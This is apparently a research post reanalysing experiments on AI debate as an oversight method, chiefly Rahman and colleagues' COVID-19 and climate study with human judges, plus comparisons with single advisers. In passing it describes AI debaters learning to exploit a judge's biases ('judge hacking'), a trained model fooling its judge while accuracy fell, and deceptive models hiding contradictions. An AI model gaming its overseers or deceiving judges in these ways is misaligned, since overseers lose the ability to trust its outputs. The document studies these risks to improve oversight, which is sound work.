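Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, one debater, Alice, tries to prove a statement and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he chooses. He can overwrite a mistake that Alice's argument depends on, but he can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. To prove that vaccines saved more people than they killed, she would need several independent lines of evidence, so that her argument would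 hold even if Bob overwrote the judge's answers about the death records.

Irving explains that the weak point is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer the debate into that 1%. Researchers can see which questions debaters raise, but they still have to assume how often the judge gets those wrong. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was to pay for slower, more expert answers to a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, which sets the safety margin by how much error the system can allow for and still be useful.

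Another objection to the post was that all the questions relevant to one problem might be a tiny fraction of the total. Questions about vaccines, for example, are a small share of everything one could ask a person. Bob could then overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice could never prove any claim about vaccines, true or false. That is safer than accepting falsehoods, but it would make debate useless on the subject.

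Training makes a judge's predictable mistakes more dangerous because it rewards any tactic that wins. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. Kenton and colleagues caught their single player fooling its judge because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems and could see accuracy fall while rewards rose. On a contested claim, the only warning would come from comparing verdicts with an answer key, and if the people who wrote the key shared the judge's bias, a debater exploiting it would seem to be improving.

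### When both sides are wrong

The four-premise argument assumes that one of the debaters is right. In experiments published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let both debaters write their own solutions to programming tasks and logic puzzles, so both could be wrong, and allowed the judge to rule that both were. On programming tasks where both debaters, copies of GPT-5-mini, had failed, the judge, the weaker model GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing from two advisers who didn't respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

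Their later experiments with Goyal suggest a remedy: the critic should only assess the proposed solution, not offer a rival one. This left the judge without a second wrong answer to choose, and in the three pairs where debate helped, it made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions.

When debaters argue over whether a claim is true or false, both answers can be misleading, because many contested claims are partly true. One example is the claim "COVID-19 vaccines stop people from passing on the virus". Vaccination made people less likely to infect others, but it didn't stop them altogether, and the protection faded. One debater can cite the reduction and the other can cite outbreaks among vaccinated people, so both will have good evidence for a misleading answer.

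Two judges might come away from that debate with the same accurate understanding but still have to choose between "true" and "false". The mainstream judge will probably round up to "true" and the skeptical judge down to "false". They would then appear to disagree, and one of them would be wrong according to the answer key. Asking for a probability doesn't solve this, because 50% could mean either "half true" or "I have no idea".

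Irving and colleagues' original proposal let both debaters give the same answer and let either admit ignorance. Later experiments, including the one by Rahman and colleagues, assigned sides in order to control what judges heard. Carro and colleagues also required the debaters to keep to opposing lines of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise make the same case in different words. If a claim is partly true, though, that shared case might be the most accurate one a judge could hear.

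Researchers could add "partly true" as a third answer, but judges who didn't want to give up a belief could always choose it. Irving and colleagues faced the same difficulty with admissions of ignorance, and wanted judges to reward an admission only if the debater showed that the ignorance was justified. Researchers could likewise require a debater who argues for "partly true" to say which part is true, so that the opponent could attack that claim.

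## The COVID-19 and climate experiment with human judges

Rahman and colleagues directly tested whether debate corrects people who already have opinions on a subject. In 448 debates about COVID-19 claims, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference arose because judges who started with the right answer kept it more often after debates than after consultancies.

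### Finding people with firm beliefs

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific already had members' answers on whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines, so the researchers could invite people from both sides. They surveyed 650 people about their backgrounds, their politics and their opinions on vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. They then shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, and from these chose 68, half with mainstream views and half skeptical.

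About one in ten of the people surveyed became judges. Filtering for clear-cut beliefs probably removed many people with mixed views, such as those who trust masks but doubt vaccines. The researchers also dropped people who rushed or gave thin answers, so the judges were probably more careful than the average person with the same opinions.

GPT-4o matched claims to the survey questions, so that each judge assessed claims on subjects they had already given an opinion about. This should have made prior beliefs more relevant than a random draw would, even if few people feel strongly about some of the claims, such as the one about bats. Each judge received at most 15 claims.

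### Inside a session

To give the debaters and advisers sources to cite, the researchers collected the top 15 Google results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short search snippets into longer passages. Reliable sources were easy to find, but for misinformation the researchers often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the results. The side arguing for the truth therefore probably had better material, as it usually would outside an experiment. But GPT-4o had written part of what both sides cited. The researchers took care to keep its passages faithful to the original sources, but the judges couldn't compare them.

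One claim was that talking can propel thousands of droplets so small that they stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. Suppose a judge marks it true with a confidence of 60, and the adviser in a consultancy session has to argue that it is false. The adviser might open with evidence that most droplets soon fall to the ground. The judge must then write a comment of at least 50 characters, the length of "What about the droplets too small to fall quickly?" The adviser answers in the second round and presents its final evidence in the third. The judge comments after each round, but gets no answer to a weak point first raised after the third.

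The three rounds of a debate are opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments. Two debaters write in each round, so the judge reads six messages instead of three. Sessions of both kinds took about 11 minutes on average, including the judge's own writing, which left little time to study a technical argument.

### Right answers kept and lost

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many judges changed their answers:

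| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right before | 283 | 275 |
| Harmful reversals (right to wrong) | 43 | 85 |
| Beneficial reversals (wrong to right) | 74 | 79 |
| Right after | 314 | 269 |

Judges gave up 15% of their right answers after debates and 31% after consultancies. They corrected 45% of their wrong answers after debates and 46% after consultancies, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. If judges had given up right answers as often after debates as after consultancies, accuracy after debate would also have been about 60%.

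Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this result. Judges changed their answers less often after debates (26% of sessions against 37%), but they gave up fewer right answers and about as many wrong ones. If debates had only made them more stubborn, they would have given up fewer of both.

If the sessions were independent and the two procedures worked equally well, a lead at least as large as debate's 10 points would occur less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). Judges in debates were already 1.8 points ahead before they heard any arguments, so the gap widened by about 8 points during the sessions. Debate's lead was also much larger among mainstream judges than among skeptical ones. The small drop in accuracy under consultancy could easily be chance, since only six more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

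At these rates, debate would help a group only if fewer than about 75% of its judges start out right. The rates might well differ among better-informed judges, but a seven-point gain among judges who began at 63% does not guarantee that better-informed judges would gain too.

### Confidence and calibration

Rahman and colleagues also report that final verdicts correlated more strongly with the truth after debates (0.41) than after consultancies (0.20). This adds almost nothing to the accuracy figures. When true and false are equally common among both the claims and the answers, the correlation is

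correlation = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which gives 0.40 for debate and 0.20 for consultancy.

The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Their stated confidence after consultancies was therefore less useful than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Accuracy explains only a small part of the poor consultancy score. Judges who were right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would have scored 0.24. To score 0.335 with the same accuracy, they would have had to report about 91% confidence every time.

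The same calculation for debate gives judges who are right 70% of the time and always report about 85% confidence. Real judges varied their confidence, but they were overconfident after both procedures, especially when they reported more than 80%. Anyone using these verdicts to train an AI system therefore has reason to discount the judges' reported confidence, even after a debate.

When confidence in a wrong answer counts as negative, debate moved judges about 15 points toward the truth on average, and consultancy moved them about 3 points away. Judges who switch answers affect these averages most. A judge who switches from a wrong answer held at 70 to a right one held at 70 gains 140 points, so a net 7% of judges switching to the truth could produce about 10 of debate's 15 points. The rest would come from judges who kept their answer but became more or less sure of it.

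### Judges who were sure at the start

Rahman and colleagues also sorted the sessions by the judge's confidence in the first answer. They called confidence up to 40 low, 40 to 70 moderate, and 70 to 100 strong. The counts below are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Initial confidence | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
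| Low | Debate | 34 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Low | Consultancy | 27 of 55 | 31 of 55 | 40.7% | 53.6% |
| Moderate | Debate | 89 of 159 | 106 of 159 | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Moderate | Consultancy | 87 of 158 | 89 of 158 | 35.6% | 46.5% |
| Strong | Debate | 160 of 229 | 162 of 229 | 13.1% | 33.3% |
| Strong | Consultancy | 161 of 235 | 149 of 235 | 26.7% | 41.9% |

In about half of all sessions, the judge began with strong confidence in an answer. Debate raised accuracy in those sessions only from 69.9% to 70.7%, because 23 judges switched to the right answer and 21 switched away from it. All the debates together produced a net gain of 31 right answers, 29 of which came from sessions in which the judge began with low or moderate confidence.

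Confident judges who started out wrong corrected themselves in 33.3% of debates and 41.9% of consultancies. The difference could be chance (p = 0.29), but it doesn't support the idea that debate is better at correcting people who are sure of a mistake. A plausible reason for the lower rate in debates is that the judge always hears a case for the answer they already prefer, whereas in a consultancy nobody argues for that answer when the adviser is right.

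Debate still did better than consultancy among confident judges, because consultancy made them less accurate. They abandoned about a quarter of their right answers after consultancies and about an eighth after debates. Of the confident judges, 70% were right beforehand, and judges who are right benefit from hearing someone defend their answer when it is attacked.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest when judges were least sure. Among low-confidence judges, 76.7% were right after debates, compared with 56.4% after consultancies (p = 0.02). In the consultancies, these judges dropped 41% of their right answers and 54% of their wrong ones, which is not far from switching at random. The low-confidence groups were small, with 60 debates and 55 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues describe the differences in final accuracy at moderate and strong confidence as approaching significance,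 and the p-values calculated from the counts are roughly 0.06 and 0.09.

These figures show that debate helped little when judges were sure of a specific answer. They don't measure how debate affects people whose wider beliefs are at stake, since someone can be 90% sure that talking produces tiny droplets without having any stake in it.

### How the debaters argued

To classify the arguments the judges had read, Rahman and colleagues used a list of persuasion strategies devised by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who had studied AI conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how much each strategy appeared in the transcripts, and the researchers counted a strategy only when both models detected it.

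Conflicting evidence (facts that contradict the other answer) was the most common strategy. It appeared for about 67% of claims in debates and 43% to 56% in consultancies, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the adviser was right. Appeals to critical thinking appeared for 25% to 28% of claims in debates and 15% to 23% in consultancies. Alternative explanations were about equally common in both. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare.

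The debaters seldom showed that the opponent's case failed on its own terms, which is what the theory of debate most relies on. The raters found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies for only 7% or 8% of claims, compared with at most 3% in consultancies. Mostly the debaters answered evidence with other evidence. A judge who can't open the sources then has to decide which set of studies sounds more convincing, and a fluent summary of a bad source can sound as convincing as a summary of a good one.

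Advisers and debaters on the wrong side appealed to critical thinking more often than those on the right side, so judges should not take an invitation to question everything as a sign of honesty. However, the figures measure only how often each strategy appeared, so a rare strategy may have changed more minds than a common one. GPT-4o also rated its own text, although requiring a second model to agree reduces that problem.

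### Fewer people than sessions

The 896 sessions came from only 68 judges. All of them took part in consultancies, averaging about 6.6 each. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, where they averaged about 8.8 each.

Because judges took part in repeated sessions, one unusually gullible judge can account for several harmful reversals. The published comparisons of reversals appear not to account for this. Confident judges who started out wrong corrected themselves in 23 of 69 debates and 31 of 74 consultancies. A standard test that treats every session as having a different judge gives p = 0.29 for this difference, the same as the published value. Rahman and colleagues did allow for differences between individual judges in separate models of how general beliefs affected accuracy.

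A common correction divides the number of sessions by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of sessions per judge and ρ measures how alike one judge's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.1, the 448 debates would carry as much information as about 250 independent ones. The p-value for the 10-point lead would rise from about 0.002 to about 0.015, and with a ρ of 0.2 it would be about 0.04. The overall lead would probably survive, then, but several of the smaller comparisons would not. The correction is also rough. It ignores the fact that many judges took part in both procedures, which could make the comparison more precise. It also ignores the reuse of the same 121 claims, which makes it less precise.

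A more serious weakness is that the researchers chose the 51 debate judges for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning in the consultancies. Such judges may be harder to talk out of a right answer, which is where debate had its advantage. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though. Assuming all 68 judges did the same number of consultancies, the 17 who left would have had to be right only about 30% of the time for the other 51 to have been right 70% of the time, as they were in debates. If the 17 had done no better than chance, the other 51 would have been right in about 63% of consultancies, and debate's lead among them would shrink to about 7 points.

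Practice is harder to rule out. Every debate judge had already done the consultancies, so they had seen how GPT-4o argues and had perhaps caught it in an error. Judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate in the debate phase, so they hadn't learned much about COVID-19, but they may have learned to be suspicious of GPT-4o. Having half the judges start with debates would have controlled for this.

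The design also does not show which part of a debate helps. Debate judges read twice as many messages as consultancy judges, including a case for each answer. Either difference could have helped judges keep right answers even if the debaters had never responded to each other. Elasky and Nakasako's comparison with two advisers who work separately would isolate the effect of rebuttal, and having some judges answer twice without reading anything would show how often judges change their answers on their own. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, and a stronger debater could be better both at exposing errors and at hiding them.

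### Climate claims

In the June 2025 version, only language models judged climate claims. Rahman and colleagues added human judges on climate change for the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

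Debate also came out ahead on climate, which is encouraging, but its lead was smaller, at only 4 points. In the COVID-19 sessions, debate's advantage lay in keeping judges who started out right from switching to the wrong answer. With the same reversal rates, its lead on climate would therefore depend mainly on how many judges started out right, and a 4-point lead would require that only about 30% did, which is worse than guessing. Unless chance explains the difference, debate was probably less effective on climate than on COVID-19 at protecting right answers or at correcting wrong ones.

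A 4-point difference is also hard to establish. With 448 sessions of each kind and accuracy around 65%, a difference that size would have a p-value of about 0.2 even if every session were independent. An experiment would need roughly 2,200 independent sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

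## Whether the judge's ideology changes the result

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report in their summary that debate helps mainstream judges most. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptical ones, because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The difference between these leads could still be due to chance.

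### Political stance, general belief and the answer to one claim

A judge can vote for the left, distrust vaccines because they distrust drug companies, and correctly reject the claim that hydroxychloroquine is "consistently effective" in hospital patients. A judge's political stance, general beliefs and answer on a specific claim are separate, and each only roughly predicts the others.

Rahman and colleagues recorded all three, classing political stance as conservative, liberal or moderate, but they split their results by general belief. They used political stance only in their analysis of consultancy, as a control variable. For debates, they chose the control variables with a stepwise procedure, which replaced political stance with whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area. The experiment therefore compares people who trust mainstream views of COVID-19 with people who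 distrust them, and is a poor guide to how liberals and conservatives differ.

### How biased were these judges?

Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and skeptical judges 62.0%. Before the consultancies, the figures were 63.4% and 59.3%. Across both sets of sessions, mainstream judges started about 3 points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce (p is roughly 0.3 if every session is treated as independent).

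That gap is surprisingly small for people chosen for their opposite beliefs. If general beliefs had decided the answer on a tenth of the claims, and mainstream judges had always been right on those claims and skeptical judges always wrong, the gap would have been 10 points, about the largest consistent with the data.

One explanation is that most of the claims, like the one about bats, had little to do with anyone's convictions. But some were about two subjects the survey covered, whether hydroxychloroquine works and whether people without symptoms can spread the virus. For those claims, a judge's general belief is close to an answer.

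Beliefs may also have influenced many answers while their effects on accuracy canceled out. A judge who distrusts masks and has faith in hydroxychloroquine could be led by those beliefs to the right answer on whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones and the wrong answer on the claim about the drug. The judge would be right half the time even if general beliefs had decided both answers. To detect this, researchers would have to mark in advance which answer each general belief favors, then count how often each group gives it.

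If the judges' beliefs hardly affected their answers, the debates had little bias to correct, and the 7-point gain shows mainly that debate helps people who don't know much about a claim. If the beliefs did affect the answers but the effects canceled out, the debates may have corrected a lot of bias or none, and we can't tell which from each group's average accuracy. A stronger test would use only claims on which mainstream and skeptical people give clearly different first answers.

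### The results for each group

The table shows accuracy and reversals as percentages of all sessions. Reversal figures that were not published are calculated from the accuracy figures and the share of judges who changed their answers.

| | Mainstream, debate | Mainstream, consultancy | Skeptical, debate | Skeptical, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 232 | 227 | 216 | 221 |
| Right before | 64.2% | 63.4% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
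| Right after | 71.1% | 55.9% | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| Harmful reversals | 8.6% | 22.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Beneficial reversals | 15.5% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

Mainstream judges switched from wrong answers to right ones equally often after debates and consultancies. Debate did better in that group almost entirely because judges switched from right answers to wrong ones far less often than after consultancies (p < 0.01). Skeptical judges also abandoned right answers less often after debates, but they corrected wrong ones slightly less often too.

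Confidence followed the same pattern. When confidence in a wrong answer counts as negative, debate moved mainstream judges 15.3 points toward the truth and skeptical judges 14.6. Consultancy moved skeptical judges 6.9 points toward the truth and mainstream judges 12.6 points away from it. Consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time, also made mainstream judges less accurate. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became more confident, by 20.0 points after consultancies and 9.9 after debates.

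Debate "helps mainstream judges most" when the alternative is hearing one adviser of this unreliable kind, because the adviser did mainstream judges more harm than skeptical ones. Both groups gained equally from debate when the alternative was hearing nobody.

### Testing the difference between the groups

Debate's lead was statistically significant among mainstream judges but not among skeptical judges. (One caption gives p < 0.01 for the skeptical judges, but the text gives 0.2, and the counts also indicate that the result is not significant.) This difference in significance doesn't show that debate's advantage depends on judges' general beliefs, because each lead is an estimate with a margin of error.

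If we treat every session as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 6 to 24 points among mainstream judges and about −4 to 14 points among skeptical judges. Only the first interval excludes zero, but that doesn't show that the leads differ from each other. A true lead of 10 points in both groups would fit the data. When the groups are compared directly, the lead is about 10 points larger among mainstream judges, with an interval from −2 to 23.

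Rahman and colleagues made this comparison with a regression model of the odds that a verdict is right:

log odds of a right verdict = β₀ + β₁ × belief + β₂ × procedure + β₃ × (belief × procedure) + β₄ × AI experience + *u*.

Here *u* allows some judges to be better than others, and β₃, the interaction, measures how much the effect of the procedure depends on the judge's belief. The raw counts show what it means:

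- After debates, mainstream judges gave 165 right verdicts and 67 wrong ones, and skeptical judges gave 149 and 67. The mainstream odds of being right were 1.11 times the skeptical odds.
- After consultancies, mainstream judges gave 127 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, and skeptical judges gave 142 and 79. The mainstream odds were 0.71 times the skeptical odds.

Dividing 1.11 by 0.71 gives about 1.56. The model, which also accounts for individual judges and their experience with AI, gives 1.55. A value of 1 would mean that general belief makes no difference to debate's advantage. The 95% interval is 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a large one.

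The same uncertainty also undermines the researchers' conclusion that debate equalizes the two groups while consultancy favors skeptics. In their separate models, neither group was clearly more accurate after consultancies (p = 0.11) or debates (p = 0.66). The lack of a clear gap after debates doesn't establish that the groups were equally accurate.

The evidence that the groups differ is somewhat stronger for harmful reversals. Debate reduced them more among mainstream judges than among skeptical ones (p of about 0.06, before correcting for repeated sessions by the same judge). The researchers' selection of judges for the debates could also have affected one group more than the other. If they mostly left out mainstream judges who had believed whatever the adviser told them, debate's measured advantage among mainstream judges would be too large.

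Detecting a difference between the leads of two equal-sized groups takes four times as many sessions as detecting an overall lead of the same size, because the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall lead. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference seen here, researchers would need about 2,600 independent sessions instead of 896.

The results on climate claims are unlikely to settle whether the judge's ideology matters. In the NeurIPS version, Rahman and colleagues again report that mainstream judges benefit most, but debate's overall lead on climate was only about 4 points. Unless the climate experiment was very large, its results for mainstream and skeptical judges would be even harder to distinguish.

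### Why one adviser might mislead mainstream judges more

If the difference is real, the consultancy sessions offer some clues about its cause. The table shows how many judges ended with the right answer, grouped by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge was right at the start.

| | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, judge right at first | 62 of 68 (91.2%) | 59 of 67 (88.1%) |
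| Adviser right, judge wrong at first | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 31 of 43 (72.1%) |
| Adviser wrong, judge right at first | 30 of 76 (39.5%) | 39 of 64 (60.9%) |
| Adviser wrong, judge wrong at first | 4 of 43 (9.3%) | 13 of 47 (27.7%) |

When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges and 60.9% of skeptical judges kept their answer. If the sessions were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but it is one of many comparisons that someone could pick out after seeing the results. Skeptical judges were even more likely to correct a mistake that the adviser was encouraging.

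In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched to the adviser's side in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) where the adviser argued against their first answer. Mainstream judges switched in 66% of these sessions and skeptical judges in 52%. These counts suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that an adviser who disagrees with the judge often provokes resistance.

Greater deference is therefore a plausible explanation. Researchers assigned the adviser's side at random, so before the consultancies both groups agreed with that side about half the time. Afterwards, mainstream judges agreed with the adviser in 78% of sessions and skeptical judges in 67%. The adviser quoted evidence and cited web pages, which may have impressed people who generally trust published research. Someone who thinks official sources lied about vaccines is used to disbelieving well-referenced arguments. In a debate, both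 sides cite sources, so a judge can't decide by deferring to the side that has references. That would explain why mainstream judges did no worse than skeptical judges after debates.

If mainstream judges are more deferential, they should follow good advice more often as well as bad. With a right adviser, they did only slightly better, with 86% ending up right compared with 82% of skeptical judges. With a wrong adviser, 29% of mainstream judges and 47% of skeptical judges ended up right. Skeptical judges lost little by being harder to convince, perhaps because right advisers had better evidence and could overcome their doubts. The skeptical judges in this sample may also have been better at spotting weak arguments, as the researchers had excluded people who gave thin answers, leaving skeptics who were willing to explain themselves.

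The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure trust. Judges reported their experience with tools such as ChatGPT, but people can use a chatbot every day without believing it. Surveys of trust in AI by political party would be only indirect evidence, since the groups differed in their beliefs about COVID-19 and each could include people of any party. Trusting AI companies is also different from trusting an argument with references. Researchers could test deference by asking judges beforehand how much they trust AI systems and cited research, then removing the citations from half the consultancies. If deference to sources is the cause, mainstream judges should abandon fewer correct answers without the citations.

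Mainstream judges happened to get a wrong adviser slightly more often (52% of sessions against 50%), but this explains little of the difference. An even split would have raised their final accuracy by only about 1.4 points. Advisers also couldn't have deliberately exploited one group, because in these sessions they knew nothing about the judge's beliefs. However, the groups may have received somewhat different claims, because the researchers matched claims to judges' survey questions.

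### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Psychologists have much more evidence on political stance, though not from debates. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments on partisan bias, which had more than 18,000 participants in total. They defined partisan bias as rating the same information more favorably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them.

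Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, with average correlations of 0.235 and 0.255, although some psychologists had expected conservatives to be more biased. The overall correlation was 0.245. If half of all participants approved of the information they read, that correlation means about 62% approved when it suited their politics and 38% when it didn't. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, the pattern was similar whether people were evaluating scientific information or policy ideas.

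In *False Equivalence* (2019), the psychologists Baron and Jost disputed the result. According to the reply from Ditto's team, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Baron and Jost argued that the choice of studies favored a finding of equal bias, that the studies measured rational Bayesian updating rather than bias, and that social psychology is more prone to false equivalence than to favoring liberals. Ditto's team answered that the studies covered many issues central to current political conflict and compared the two sides fairly.

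The objection about Bayesian updating is the most serious for anyone applying the result to judges. Tappin and colleagues raised the same problem about experiments on motivated reasoning. Equal correlations could mean that liberals and conservatives are equally biased, or that both start out equally sure of opposite conclusions and neither is biased. The two sides could even differ in bias despite equal correlations, if one side's doubts were better founded than the other's. The meta-analysis is still useful, because the combined experiments give good evidence that people on both sides rate unwelcome information lower, whatever the reason.

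The objection about the choice of studies is harder to assess, since an average over 51 experiments depends on which issues researchers chose to test. Conservatives might be more biased about climate change and liberals about some other subject, and the average would not show either difference. Ditto's team urged researchers to avoid broad generalizations about political differences that ignore time and context. For example, the meta-analysis first appeared in 2018, so it could not include experiments about COVID-19.

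Partisan bias can make one group of judges less accurate than the other even if it is equally strong in both. Suppose unbiased judges would be right on 65% of a set of claims, and bias makes each group 10 percentage points more likely to choose the answer that suits it. If the mainstream answer is correct on 80% of the claims, mainstream judges will be right on 75% of those and 55% of the rest, or 71% overall. Skeptical judges will be right on 59%. With the same amount of bias, both groups will be right on 65% if each side's preferred answer is correct on half the claims.

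## Debate compared with an adviser who is usually right

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate beat an adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time by 10 points. That doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary AI assistant, which is usually right. Researchers still use the weaker comparison. In their 2026 study, for example, Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser a statement to defend and didn't allow it to concede.

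### How reliable the adviser has to be

The sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran make it possible to estimate when one adviser would do as well as debate. Judges ended with the right answer in 183 of 218 sessions with a right adviser (83.9%) and in 86 of 230 with a wrong one (37.4%). If an adviser is right with probability *r*, then

judges' accuracy = 0.839*r* + 0.374(1 − *r*).

An adviser who is right about 70% of the time would match debate's 70.1%. One who is right 75% of the time would bring judges to 72%, and one who is right 90% of the time would bring them to 79%. The break-even point is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 58% to 83% even if every session were independent. It is 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for skeptical ones, because wrong advisers misled mainstream judges more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

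Advisers who were right were also much better than debates at correcting judges' mistakes. They changed the judge's mind in 62 of the 83 sessions where the judge started out wrong (75%), compared with 45% for debates.

The calculation assumes that judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way as a less reliable one. They might trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. A judge who accepted everything would be right as often as the adviser. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, that judge would be too, compared with 79% from the formula. In that case, judges who weighed the arguments themselves would be less accurate than if they had simply accepted the advice.

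An adviser that picks its own answer also makes different mistakes from one that is assigned an answer. Rahman and colleagues decided at random when the adviser would be wrong, so its wrong answers were spread across easy and hard claims. A real assistant errs mostly on hard claims, where judges are least likely to notice the error. It may defend its own mistakes more persuasively than assigned ones, since Carro, Mester and colleagues found in 2025 that models argue better for positions they already hold.

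### A model that was right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues tested people with this more realistic kind of adviser. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with a language model and gave a new probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Before chatting, half of them read two arguments that a model had written, one for each answer.

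Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant overall benefit. The two groups together were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

The arguments helped when the model was wrong. On those questions, people who had read both sides were more accurate (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, they also moved less toward the model's answer. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% to about 74% if they had read both arguments, and to about 83% if they hadn't. Because the model was usually right, this caution gave the group that read both arguments worse Brier scores.

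The study can also be used to check the break-even calculation. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies they were right in about 82% of the other cases. The corresponding figures from the COVID-19 consultancies are 37.4% and 83.9%, which suggests that people don't behave very differently with a more reliable adviser.

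The match is partly luck, though, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model changed its position during the chat and supported the right answer, so the participant had no error to catch. Excluding those cases, people overcame a wrong adviser only about 30% of the time. In 40 of the other cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, and a deceptive model would try to avoid doing so.

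Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with language models as judges. When the AI chose its own side, judges were not consistently more accurate overall with debate than with a single adviser. Debate made them more accurate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer but less accurate when it had chosen the right one. Recchia and colleagues did not find this loss of accuracy in their human judges.

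For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave a probability, read the model's written answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and gave a second probability. They then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. Half of them also received a model-generated list of things to look up to help them check the answer. The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to useful information.

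Participants who researched the model's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave, when each right answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of an answer. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word. Checking the Lojban for "at the funeral" would have confirmed part of the model's explanation without helping anyone choose.

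Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but online material about a question that misleads a model may also be misleading, and could sway an unbiased reader too. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had the model's help. A group of ten is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

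In more encouraging earlier work, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong.

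Even these advisers may be too easy for debate to beat. Roger's original proposal for open consultancy was to train the adviser to convince the judge, which neither Kenton's team nor Recchia's did. A trained adviser would probably be more persuasive, both when right and when wrong.

### Explanations for and against a claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler version of the choice between one adviser and two. It asked 80 people to check 20 claims each, which other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims, with a short explanation. Another saw one explanation of why the claim was true and one of why it was false, which amounts to a debate with one turn each.

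Showing readers explanations for and against a claim worked better than showing them a single explanation when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but worse when it was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The explanation against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, but the explanation for it included a made-up third-place ranking. Readers had no way to check, and the false ranking misled some of them.

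In about 27% of the written reasons for their decisions, participants also relied on the fact that both explanations supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes called a claim true even when told to argue that it was false. Judges shouldn't count on this help, because stronger models are less likely to reveal the answer this way.

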